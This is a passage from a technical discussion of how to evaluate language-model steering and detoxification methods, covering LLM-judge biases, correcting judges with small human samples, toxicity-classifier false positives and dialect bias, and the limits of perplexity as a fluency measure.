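Some of the agreement between people and a judge comes from the instructions they receive. AxBench gives the top concept rating for "stronger and more natural integration". Xenos and colleagues found that people gave lower ratings when the concept didn't suit the request, for example fishing in an answer about tax. They told their raters that "natural" refers only to how the concept fits into the sentences, not to whether it suits the request. This is a fair way to measure whether steering worked, but the ratings don't show whether readers would welcome the result.

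For emotions and personality traits, Xenos and colleagues wrote a different judge prompt, which asks for all three scores in one answer. It tells the judge to treat a strongly emotional text as still fully on task. They report the strongest effect among settings where fluency and adherence to the task are both above 85 out of 100. A reader who asked for a story about grocery shopping and got three paragraphs of despair might well say that the text had drifted from the task. Because the judge is told not to count this as drift, more of the strongly steered texts can pass the adherence threshold.

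In their prompt for attributes, Zhou and colleagues tell the judge to classify even broken text by whatever attribute it still shows, and they give "match match match" as an example of text about sports. Gibberish could therefore get a high sports score, so it is essential to read that score alongside the separate fluency score.

The prompt for comparing two texts can also change the number of ties. Zeng and colleagues told their judge to choose a text only if the difference was obvious at a glance, and otherwise to answer "Tie". Their main measure counts a tie as 0, the same as a wrong answer. A method that is right on 40% of pairs and tied on the rest therefore scores 0.4, as does one that is right on 40% and wrong on the rest. Subtracting the percentage wrong from the percentage right would give the first method +40 points and the second −20.

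The judge prompt in *DeStein* (2024), a detoxification method that steers activations, combines toxicity and relevance in a single question and discourages ties. In the DExperts evaluation, people rated about 65% of pairs equal on toxicity. If a judge had to pick a winner in all of those pairs, and chose method A's text in 60% of them because it was more relevant, A would gain 13 percentage points over the other method without being any less toxic. Asking a model judge the two questions separately takes almost no extra effort.

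### Order and length

Like a human rater, a judge may favour a text because of its position. Suppose it compares 1,000 pairs of texts, each in both orders. It chooses A's text both times in 400 pairs, B's both times in 300, and whichever text comes first in the other 300.

| Procedure | A | Tie | B | Win difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A always first | 70% | 0% | 30% | +40 |
| Random order, judged once | 55% | 0% | 45% | +10 |
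| Both orders, changed answers count as ties | 40% | 30% | 30% | +10 |

Random order keeps position bias out of the average here too, but it doesn't show how many answers depended on position. Judging both orders shows that share, here 30%, and requires only a second call to the model. A paper that reports a judge's preferences should state which procedure it used, since the one in the first row quadruples the lead.

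Zeng and colleagues randomised both the order of the outputs and the question. In a test of steering towards happiness, they sometimes asked the judge which output was happier and sometimes which was sadder. A judge that always picked the steered output because of its oddities would therefore be right only half the time. The same method would work for toxicity, by asking which text is more toxic for half of the pairs and which is less toxic for the rest.

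Rating texts one at a time avoids order bias, but length can affect both formats. A longer text has more chances to mention the target concept, and a judge may also mistake length for quality. Steering can change length too. When Zeng and colleagues built a vector from sharp and blurred pictures and applied it to text, the "low-resolution" direction produced fewer words and shorter sentences, and sometimes the word "blurry". Other vectors shortened the text much less, if at all. A judge that prefers long answers would have given the low-resolution vector a lower score partly because its outputs were shorter.

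A judge that prefers longer texts isn't necessarily biased, because longer texts may be better. The human-rated sample can help to separate the two. Suppose these are the win differences for method A:

| | Judge | People | Judge minus people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs where A's text is longer | +0.30 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Pairs where A's text is shorter | +0.05 | +0.10 | −0.05 |

People like A slightly more when its text is longer, but the judge's preference changes five times as much. If A's texts are usually longer than B's, the judge will overstate A's lead. The same breakdown works for order, topic, or any other feature that might bias a judge.

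### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

A human sample can do more than show whether the judge is trustworthy. It can correct the judge's result, using a method known as prediction-powered inference. As before, score each answer +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for a tie. Then

corrected win difference = judge's average over all pairs + average of (human − judge) over the pairs that people rated

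Suppose the judge gives A a win difference of 0.20 on 5,000 pairs. People rate 200 of those pairs, chosen at random, and favour A by 0.08 less than the judge does on the same pairs. The corrected win difference is 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12. If the corrections for individual pairs have a standard deviation of 0.6, their average has a standard error of 0.6/√200 ≈ 0.042, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.04 to 0.20. Including the sampling error from the 5,000 judged pairs widens the interval only slightly, to about 0.03 to 0.21.

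The judge's answers alone would have given an interval from about 0.18 to 0.22. This interval is narrow because the sample is large, but it does not account for the judge's bias and does not contain the corrected value. Another 20,000 judged pairs would hardly narrow the corrected interval, while 600 more human ratings would nearly halve its width.

Without the judge, the 200 human ratings would give an interval of about 0.01 to 0.23, if 40% of the answers were ties. The judge's 5,000 extra judgements therefore narrow the interval by only about a fifth. How much the judge helps depends on how closely its scores correlate with people's on single items. If the correlation is below 0.5 and the judge and people use the scale in a similar way, the simple correction is worse than ignoring the judge, because it adds more noise than it removes. A refined version avoids this by multiplying the judge's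 scores by a weight close to the correlation before making the correction.

The next table shows how many human ratings the combined data are equivalent to if the supply of judged texts is unlimited. The correlations are the ones Xenos and colleagues found for fluency and concept, a middle value, and the one from Gao and colleagues.

| Correlation between judge and people | Simple correction of 200 ratings | Weighted correction of 200 ratings |
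|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 124 | 208 |
| 0.55 | 221 | 286 |
| 0.70 | 333 | 392 |
| 0.93 | 1,370 | 1,421 |

For fluency, a judge with a correlation of 0.19 adds as much as eight more human ratings would, so a researcher might as well collect those instead. For behaviours that are easy to recognise, the judge can make the human data seven times as valuable.

The correction works only if the human-rated texts are a random sample of the judged ones, or if the researcher reweights them. Zhou and colleagues balanced their 100 texts across the judge's five fluency scores, which covers rare scores well. But if the judge gave only 5% of all texts a 5, those texts would make up 20% of the sample, and each should count a quarter as much as it would in an unweighted average. People must also answer the same question as the judge, without seeing its answer.

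Each method or pairing needs its own correction, because a judge can overrate one method and score another accurately. In Xenos and colleagues' study, the judge's average score matched the human average exactly for CCS but differed from it by 0.16 for Linear-AcT. A single correction averaged over all methods would have left part of that error in the comparison. Separate corrections require more human ratings. A researcher who splits 200 ratings evenly among four pairings has only 50 for each, which doubles the standard error of each correction compared with a single correction based on all 200.

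A correction of this kind cannot undo choices already made using the judge's scores. Xenos and colleagues set each method's steering strength at the value with the highest judge score on the evaluation prompts. Yang and colleagues did something similar for part of their tests, and acknowledge that this may make the results optimistic. Human ratings of the texts produced at the chosen strength can correct an inflated score, but people might have chosen a different strength. Xenos and colleagues' judge was stricter about fluency than their human raters, so using its scores may have led to weaker steering than readers would accept. Having people also rate a few dozen texts at neighbouring strengths would show whether the choice matters.

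## Reading preferences beside toxicity scores and perplexity

Toxicity scores, perplexity and human preferences can rank the same methods differently. DExperts has a toxicity probability of 0.128 and DAPT has 0.360, yet raters in the original study favoured DExperts by only 3 points on toxicity, and raters in the repeat favoured DAPT by 8. This is partly because raters see very few toxic texts in 240 random pairs, while a classifier scoring 250,000 continuations can measure differences in how often rare toxic text appears. A classifier can also flag text that people don't find toxic, and these mistakes make up a larger share of its flags after detoxification.

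### Toxicity scores after strong detoxification

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, compared Perspective scores with human ratings for eight versions of a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. They detoxified it in three ways, alone and in combination:

- They removed web documents with high Perspective scores before training. The strictest filter kept 22% of the documents.
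- They generated up to four continuations and used a separate classifier to pick a harmless one.
- They steered the model with PPLM.

With all three together, toxicity probability after non-toxic prompts fell from 0.44 to 0.01.

For the human study, Welbl and colleagues took 300 continuations from each version, up to 100 tokens long and trimmed to the last full sentence. At least three of 49 annotators rated how toxic each continuation was, judging only what it added to the prompt. Continuations with high toxicity scores were rare, so the researchers oversampled them and weighted the ratings to compensate. Agreement between annotators was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48.

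On average, versions with lower Perspective scores also got lower toxicity ratings from people. But among texts scoring above 0.75, people found far fewer toxic than the scores implied. This gap grew with stronger detoxification, until most of the high-scoring texts were false positives. One of them, an advertisement for double bass lessons, scored 0.95. The estimate for the version combining all three methods is very uncertain because only three of its texts scored above 0.75.

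A classifier doesn't have to get worse for this to happen. Suppose it flags 80% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones:

| Toxic texts in 10,000 | Toxic texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 95 | 19% |
| 20 | 16 | 100 | 86% |

In the second row, a method can lower its score further mainly by avoiding harmless text that the classifier misjudges as toxic. Such text might include the word "gay", which Welbl and colleagues found in 4.1% of the original model's flagged texts but in 30.2% of those from the model with the strictest training filter. Not all of these flags were mistakes. In a rough check of 50 continuations, one of the researchers judged 32% to be false positives, 34% unclear and 34% toxic.

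The problem is more serious if the same classifier was also used to build the method. The training filter used Perspective, and so did DAPT, which Liu and colleagues trained on the 2% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores. A second classifier or a sample rated by people is then needed to show that the text is less toxic by any other standard.

### Text by and about minority groups

Raters can only judge the texts they see, so they won't notice what a model has stopped writing. To measure this, Welbl and colleagues had each model predict existing human-written text and recorded its loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. The usual fluency measure instead has a separate model score the steered model's output.

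The strictest training filter raised the loss on general web text from 2.37 to 2.66 (perplexity from 10.7 to 14.3), roughly the level of a model a third of the size. Human ratings of grammar, comprehensibility and consistency barely changed, moving by at most 4 points across all versions.

The loss rose more for Wikipedia sentences about female actors than for those about male actors, although the original model had predicted both equally well. It also rose more for text about minority ethnic groups than for text about European Americans. The largest increase was for text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best.

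Dialect showed a similar pattern. The original model already had a higher loss on tweets in African American English (5.53) than in white-aligned English (4.77), and detoxification widened the gap. Welbl and colleagues say this matches a finding in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, NAACL 2021). One likely cause is the classifier, which scored 27.9% of the African American English tweets above 0.5 for toxicity, compared with 15.4% of the white-aligned tweets, so a filter based on those scores would discard a larger share of the African American English text.

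Welbl and colleagues also used the tweets as prompts:

| Model | Dialect of prompt | Toxicity probability | Average human toxicity rating (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | African American English | 0.72 | 0.11 (0.04) |
| Original | White-aligned English | 0.59 | 0.10 (0.02) |
| Strictest training filter | African American English | 0.22 | 0.02 (0.03) |
| Strictest training filter | White-aligned English | 0.14 | 0.04 (0.04) |

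They conclude that human raters found similar toxicity in the two dialects, which shows the limits of automatic scores. The evidence for this is limited because toxicity probability is based on the worst of 25 continuations, while the human rating is based on an average one. If prompts within each dialect were equally risky, the original model's toxicity probabilities would imply that 5.0% and 3.5% of single continuations were toxic. With 100 texts per group, the 1-point difference in human ratings has an interval of about ±9 points, so the study could not have detected a gap that small.

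The human ratings may also be somewhat biased, because the annotators' instructions didn't mention dialect or the fact that some groups reclaim slurs. Welbl and colleagues accept this omission for text from a language model, since the model belongs to no group, but they acknowledge that it would be wrong for some applications.

A small rise in loss doesn't show that a method treats groups fairly, either. Suppose a filter on the model's output blocks nearly every text about women, letting each one through with probability ε. The probability of such a text falls by a factor of ε at most, so the loss per token over n tokens rises by no more than

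−ln(ε) / n

With ε = 10⁻⁸ and 100 tokens, that is only 0.18, less than the 0.29 that the strictest training filter added on ordinary web text. Counting how often a model mentions each group in its own continuations would easily reveal such a filter.

### Perspective's changes and closure

Jigsaw has updated the model behind Perspective without announcing every change, so the same text could receive different scores in different years. Small changes in score can matter because toxicity probability depends on whether the worst of 25 texts crosses a threshold. If an update reduced the share of single GPT-2 continuations above the threshold from 2.9% to 2.3%, GPT-2's toxicity probability would fall from 0.52 to 0.44, which would look like mild detoxification in a results table.

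Copying a baseline's scores from an older paper is therefore risky. Welbl and colleagues took their GPT-2 and PPLM scores from the 2020 paper that introduced RealToxicityPrompts and report a 17-fold reduction relative to the copied PPLM score. A classifier update is unlikely to explain a difference that large, but it could explain a gap of a few points.

After Perspective closes on 31 December 2026, nobody will be able to reproduce its published scores exactly. Researchers can still compare old and new methods by scoring all the texts with another classifier, but only if the original researchers saved their texts. Until the closure, researchers can also score the same texts with both Perspective and a replacement to see how the two scales relate.

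Several studies already use classifiers that anyone can download and keep unchanged. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (Goyal, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) used Detoxify, and *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier built on the language model RoBERTa. Switching from Perspective need not reduce accuracy. Welbl and colleagues trained a separate classifier on public comments, and its scores correlated better with human ratings than Perspective's did for seven of their eight model versions, including the original model (0.59 against 0.49).

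A fixed classifier makes scores repeatable, but its biases remain and its 0.5 threshold may not match Perspective's, so it needs its own comparison with human ratings. An LLM judge that runs only on a company's servers could change or disappear, as Perspective did. Welbl and colleagues also want researchers to define types of toxicity and build a test set for each, which would show whether a method removes threats as well as swearing.

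### How perplexity rewards repetition

Perplexity measures predictability, and repeated text is very predictable. Suppose a ten-token sentence has a perplexity of 30, so that its mean negative log-probability is 3.40. If the model repeats the sentence three times, the reference model might give each repeated token a probability of 0.9, for a mean of 0.105. The perplexity of all 40 tokens is then

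exp( (3.40 + 3 × 0.105) / 4 ) ≈ 2.5

The text has become much worse, yet its perplexity is 12 times lower.

Macocco and colleagues print the perplexity of several continuations from models that they had conditioned to write about carrots:

| Continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| One phrase about carrots, repeated over and over | 4.29 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 |
| A fairy-tale opening about a rabbit who dreams of the sun | 17.47 |
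| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

The question is good English, but "carrot" is an unlikely word in that position and the text is too short to average out its effect. One token with a probability of 0.0001 multiplies the perplexity of an eight-token text by 3.2, but that of a 100-token text by only 1.1. Perplexity is therefore especially erratic for the 20-token continuations common in detoxification studies.

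Macocco and colleagues tested how much this matters across methods. They used four language models, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version, which is further trained to answer requests. They tried to make the models write about each of 60 concepts by prompting, additional training and three kinds of activation steering. Including the unmodified models, this gave 48 combinations with 1,000 continuations each. An LLM judge rated fluency from 0 to 2.

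Across the 48 averages, the rank correlation between perplexity and fluency was 0. Both fluent and repetitive text had low perplexity. Broken text had high perplexity, but so did the ornate text written by models with additional training. Despite the zero correlation over this mixture, perplexity may still distinguish between two similar methods if neither repeats itself.

The type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, correlated with fluency at 0.81. One steered model wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" and then repeated it. The sentence has 6 different words out of 10, for a ratio of 0.6, and after one repetition the ratio is 0.3. The ratio is easy to compute and useful for finding repetition, but a random list of different words would score the maximum of 1. Macocco and colleagues doubt that it will be sensitive enough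 for future methods whose damage is subtler.

The fluency scores in these results come from the judge, so the researchers compared its ratings with their own. They divided 1,200 random continuations among themselves and rated them without knowing which method had produced each. On fluency, they gave the same score as the judge for 1,004 of the 1,188 texts compared, with a weighted kappa of 0.62. Kappa was higher for the presence of the concept (0.78) and lower for following the instruction (0.46). On 30 shared texts, the researchers' average kappa with one another was 0.82, so the judge was a less reliable substitute for a second human rater than its 85% raw agreement on fluency suggests. The check generally supports the judge's fluency ratings, but it doesn't directly test perplexity against human opinion.

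### DExperts' perplexity and its fluency ratings

The DExperts study allows a direct comparison between fluency judgments and perplexity, because raters judged texts from methods with known perplexities. DExperts has a perplexity of 32.4. A positive number below means raters favoured DExperts.

| Compared with | Perplexity of other method | Fluency win difference, original | Fluency win difference, repeat |
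|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 25.5 | 0 | +2 |
| DAPT | 31.2 | −9 | −11 |
| PPLM | 32.6 | +6 | +6 |
| GeDi | 60.0 | +8 | +1 |

If raters' preferences followed perplexity, DExperts would lose to GPT-2, roughly tie with DAPT and PPLM, and easily beat GeDi. Instead, raters split evenly between DExperts and GPT-2 and preferred DAPT to DExperts. DExperts did beat GeDi in the original study, but the repeat study found almost no difference between them, despite GeDi's much higher perplexity.

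The perplexity gap between GPT-2 and DExperts may have little to do with quality. Liu and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2 XL, which is closely related to the model they steered and so probably predicts its unsteered text unusually well. Steering replaces some of the model's most likely words with others, which raises perplexity even when the new words are just as good. In a 20-token text, lowering one token's probability from 0.1 to 0.0008 is enough to raise perplexity from 25.5 to 32.4, and a reader might not object to one unexpected word.

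The even split is too imprecise to prove that readers noticed no difference. The preference for DAPT is firmer because it appeared in both studies. DAPT's sentences might be more coherent at the same level of predictability, or a few extreme texts might distort the averages. The published averages can't settle this, but a researcher could use the individual answers to check how often the text a rater preferred had the lower perplexity, leaving out pairs with no winner. If it did in about half of the remaining pairs, perplexity would be almost useless as a measure of what these raters consider fluent. At 70%, it would still be useful, and the DAPT result would need its own explanation.

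GeDi's texts also had the most varied vocabulary, with 0.62 distinct words per word of text across the 25 continuations of a prompt, compared with 0.58 for both DExperts and GPT-2. Its repetition penalty may have raised this ratio without making its sentences more fluent. It is still worth checking texts for repetition, but not rewarding them for ever more variety.

### Low toxicity in unreadable text

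A method can get a very low toxicity score by destroying the text, because gibberish is seldom toxic. Goyal and colleagues came close to doing this with GPT-2 Small. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into many "features", only a few of which are active at once. They found features that responded to profanity, then subtracted the corresponding direction from the activations while the model wrote continuations of 1,199 difficult prompts.

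Steering every token at one of GPT-2's layers reduced average toxicity to nearly zero at strengths of 2.0 and 2.5. But at strengths of 1.5 and above, an LLM judge rated almost all of the 250 sampled texts as not fluent. Gemma 2 2B, which is larger, mostly stayed fluent under the same steering, and its toxicity fell to 0.11. Steering GPT-2 only when a toxic feature was active also reduced fluency much less, but it left more toxicity than steering every token.

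The collapse did not show up in general ability tests. Even at maximum strength, GPT-2's accuracy on seven standard benchmarks changed little, and the largest drop was about 6%. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the model retained its knowledge but could no longer select suitable words.

It helps to report what share of texts are both non-toxic and readable. Suppose a strong setting produces no toxic text but only 5% of its output is readable, while a mild setting produces 4% toxic text and 85% readable text. The strong setting has the lower toxicity rate, but only 5% of its texts are both non-toxic and readable, compared with at least 81% for the mild setting.

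Macocco and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they steered base models towards a concept. The activation methods that worked made the text much less fluent, often because it repeated the concept. Instruction-tuned models stayed fluent, but steering did little to make them write about the concept. Prompting and additional training gave better results on both measures.

The order reversed for toxicity, which all three steering methods reduced more than prompting or additional training did. This limits AxBench's earlier finding that prompting beats steering, which concerned adding concepts. But it doesn't show that steering is the better choice overall for detoxification, because the study's fluency ratings come from the concept experiments, not the detoxified text.

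### Combining the measures

Automatic scores are cheap enough to find rare outputs and compare many strengths, while people are better at judging quality and checking the scores. A study can combine them in this order:

1. Write down the main claim and the acceptable losses, for example "less toxic than the unsteered model, with a fluency loss of no more than 10 points".
2. Generate texts at a range of strengths on development prompts. Use toxicity scores, median perplexity and a count of repeated phrases to rule out poor settings, and read a few dozen texts from the others.
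3. At the chosen strength, generate 25 new continuations for each of several thousand test prompts and score them all for toxicity.
4. Show raters random pairs from the test set, with separate questions about toxicity, fluency and topicality.
5. Ask people to rate single texts from every range of toxicity score, separately for each method, and use their ratings to correct the scores.
6. Investigate any disagreement between the measures before deciding which method is better.

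The fifth step can change the size of an improvement considerably. Here is an invented example:

| | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that the classifier flags | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| Flagged texts that people call toxic | 70% | 30% |
| Unflagged texts that people call toxic | 1% | 1% |
| Estimated share of toxic texts | 3.1% | 1.2% |

The reduction in toxicity is fivefold by the classifier's count but about 2.6-fold after correction. The classifier missed around 85% of the remaining toxic texts, so the corrected estimate depends heavily on the toxic share of unflagged texts, which a small human sample measures poorly. If people find 2 toxic texts among 200 unflagged ones, the 95% interval for that share runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. Having people rate only flagged texts would measure only false positives.

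Welbl and colleagues chose the texts for their human evaluation so that 70% had toxicity scores below 0.5 when scored together with their prompts. They limited the share of high-scoring texts partly to protect the annotators. Even so, 62% of annotators said in their most negative survey answer that the task had affected their well-being more than similar work without toxic text.

By this approach, the evidence fairly consistently favors DExperts over unsteered GPT-2. Its toxicity probability is much lower, raters in both studies found it less toxic on balance, and neither study found a clear loss of fluency or topicality. The evidence is mixed when DExperts is compared with DAPT. DExperts produces fewer texts with high toxicity scores, but raters found DAPT more fluent and did not consistently find it more toxic. A developer who worries most about rare toxic outputs might choose DExperts,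 but should first have people read the flagged texts from both methods.

### When the measures disagree

If a method has a lower toxicity score but raters show no preference, it may have reduced toxicity that was real but rare, or removed harmless text that the classifier wrongly flagged. Blind human ratings of the flagged texts can distinguish between these explanations. If people call most of the other method's flagged texts toxic, the reduction is real, and a comparison of worst samples should show it. If people call them harmless, the score has improved without much benefit to readers. It also helps to count how often terms such as "gay" or "Muslim" appear in each method's texts, flagged or not.

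Rarity can't explain a reversal, such as the 8-point preference for DAPT on toxicity in the repeat. Raters might have noticed mild rudeness below the classifier's threshold, or their opinion of a text's fluency might have influenced their answer about toxicity. A researcher can check for the influence of fluency by looking only at pairs that a rater called equally fluent. If the preference for DAPT disappears in those pairs, fluency is the more likely explanation, though the smaller sample makes this a rough test.

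When two methods have equal perplexity but raters prefer one, the spread of the perplexity values is the first thing to check, because a method that mixes repetitive texts with bizarre ones can still have an ordinary average. If the spreads are similar, raters may be responding to whether the text makes sense or to sentences that stop halfway. Asking about grammar and sense separately tests the first possibility, and repeating the analysis on complete sentences tests the second. Dinkar and colleagues suggest that fluency questions for advanced models need a precise definition of coherence, because such models rarely make grammatical errors.

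A steered text can also get a lower toxicity score because its subject has changed. In an example from Welbl and colleagues, the prompt was about what will happen to "the 99%". The original model wrote that they would be "the losers", which scored 0.71 for toxicity. The model with the strictest training filter wrote that they would be able to get the Apple Watch, which scored 0.08. The lower score is no improvement for the reader, because the first text is hardly abusive and the second has little to do with the prompt.

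Where topicality falls can indicate why. A fall on all kinds of prompts suggests that steering has damaged the model's ability to follow a text, while a fall only on prompts that mention minority groups suggests that the method avoids those groups. If the continuations all drift to the same subject, the method's training data may be responsible. When Liu and colleagues generated text directly from their sentiment experts, which were trained on film reviews, the continuations tended to drift towards films. Some changes of subject are welcome, for instance after an abusive prompt, so studies should report topicality separately for abusive and harmless prompts.
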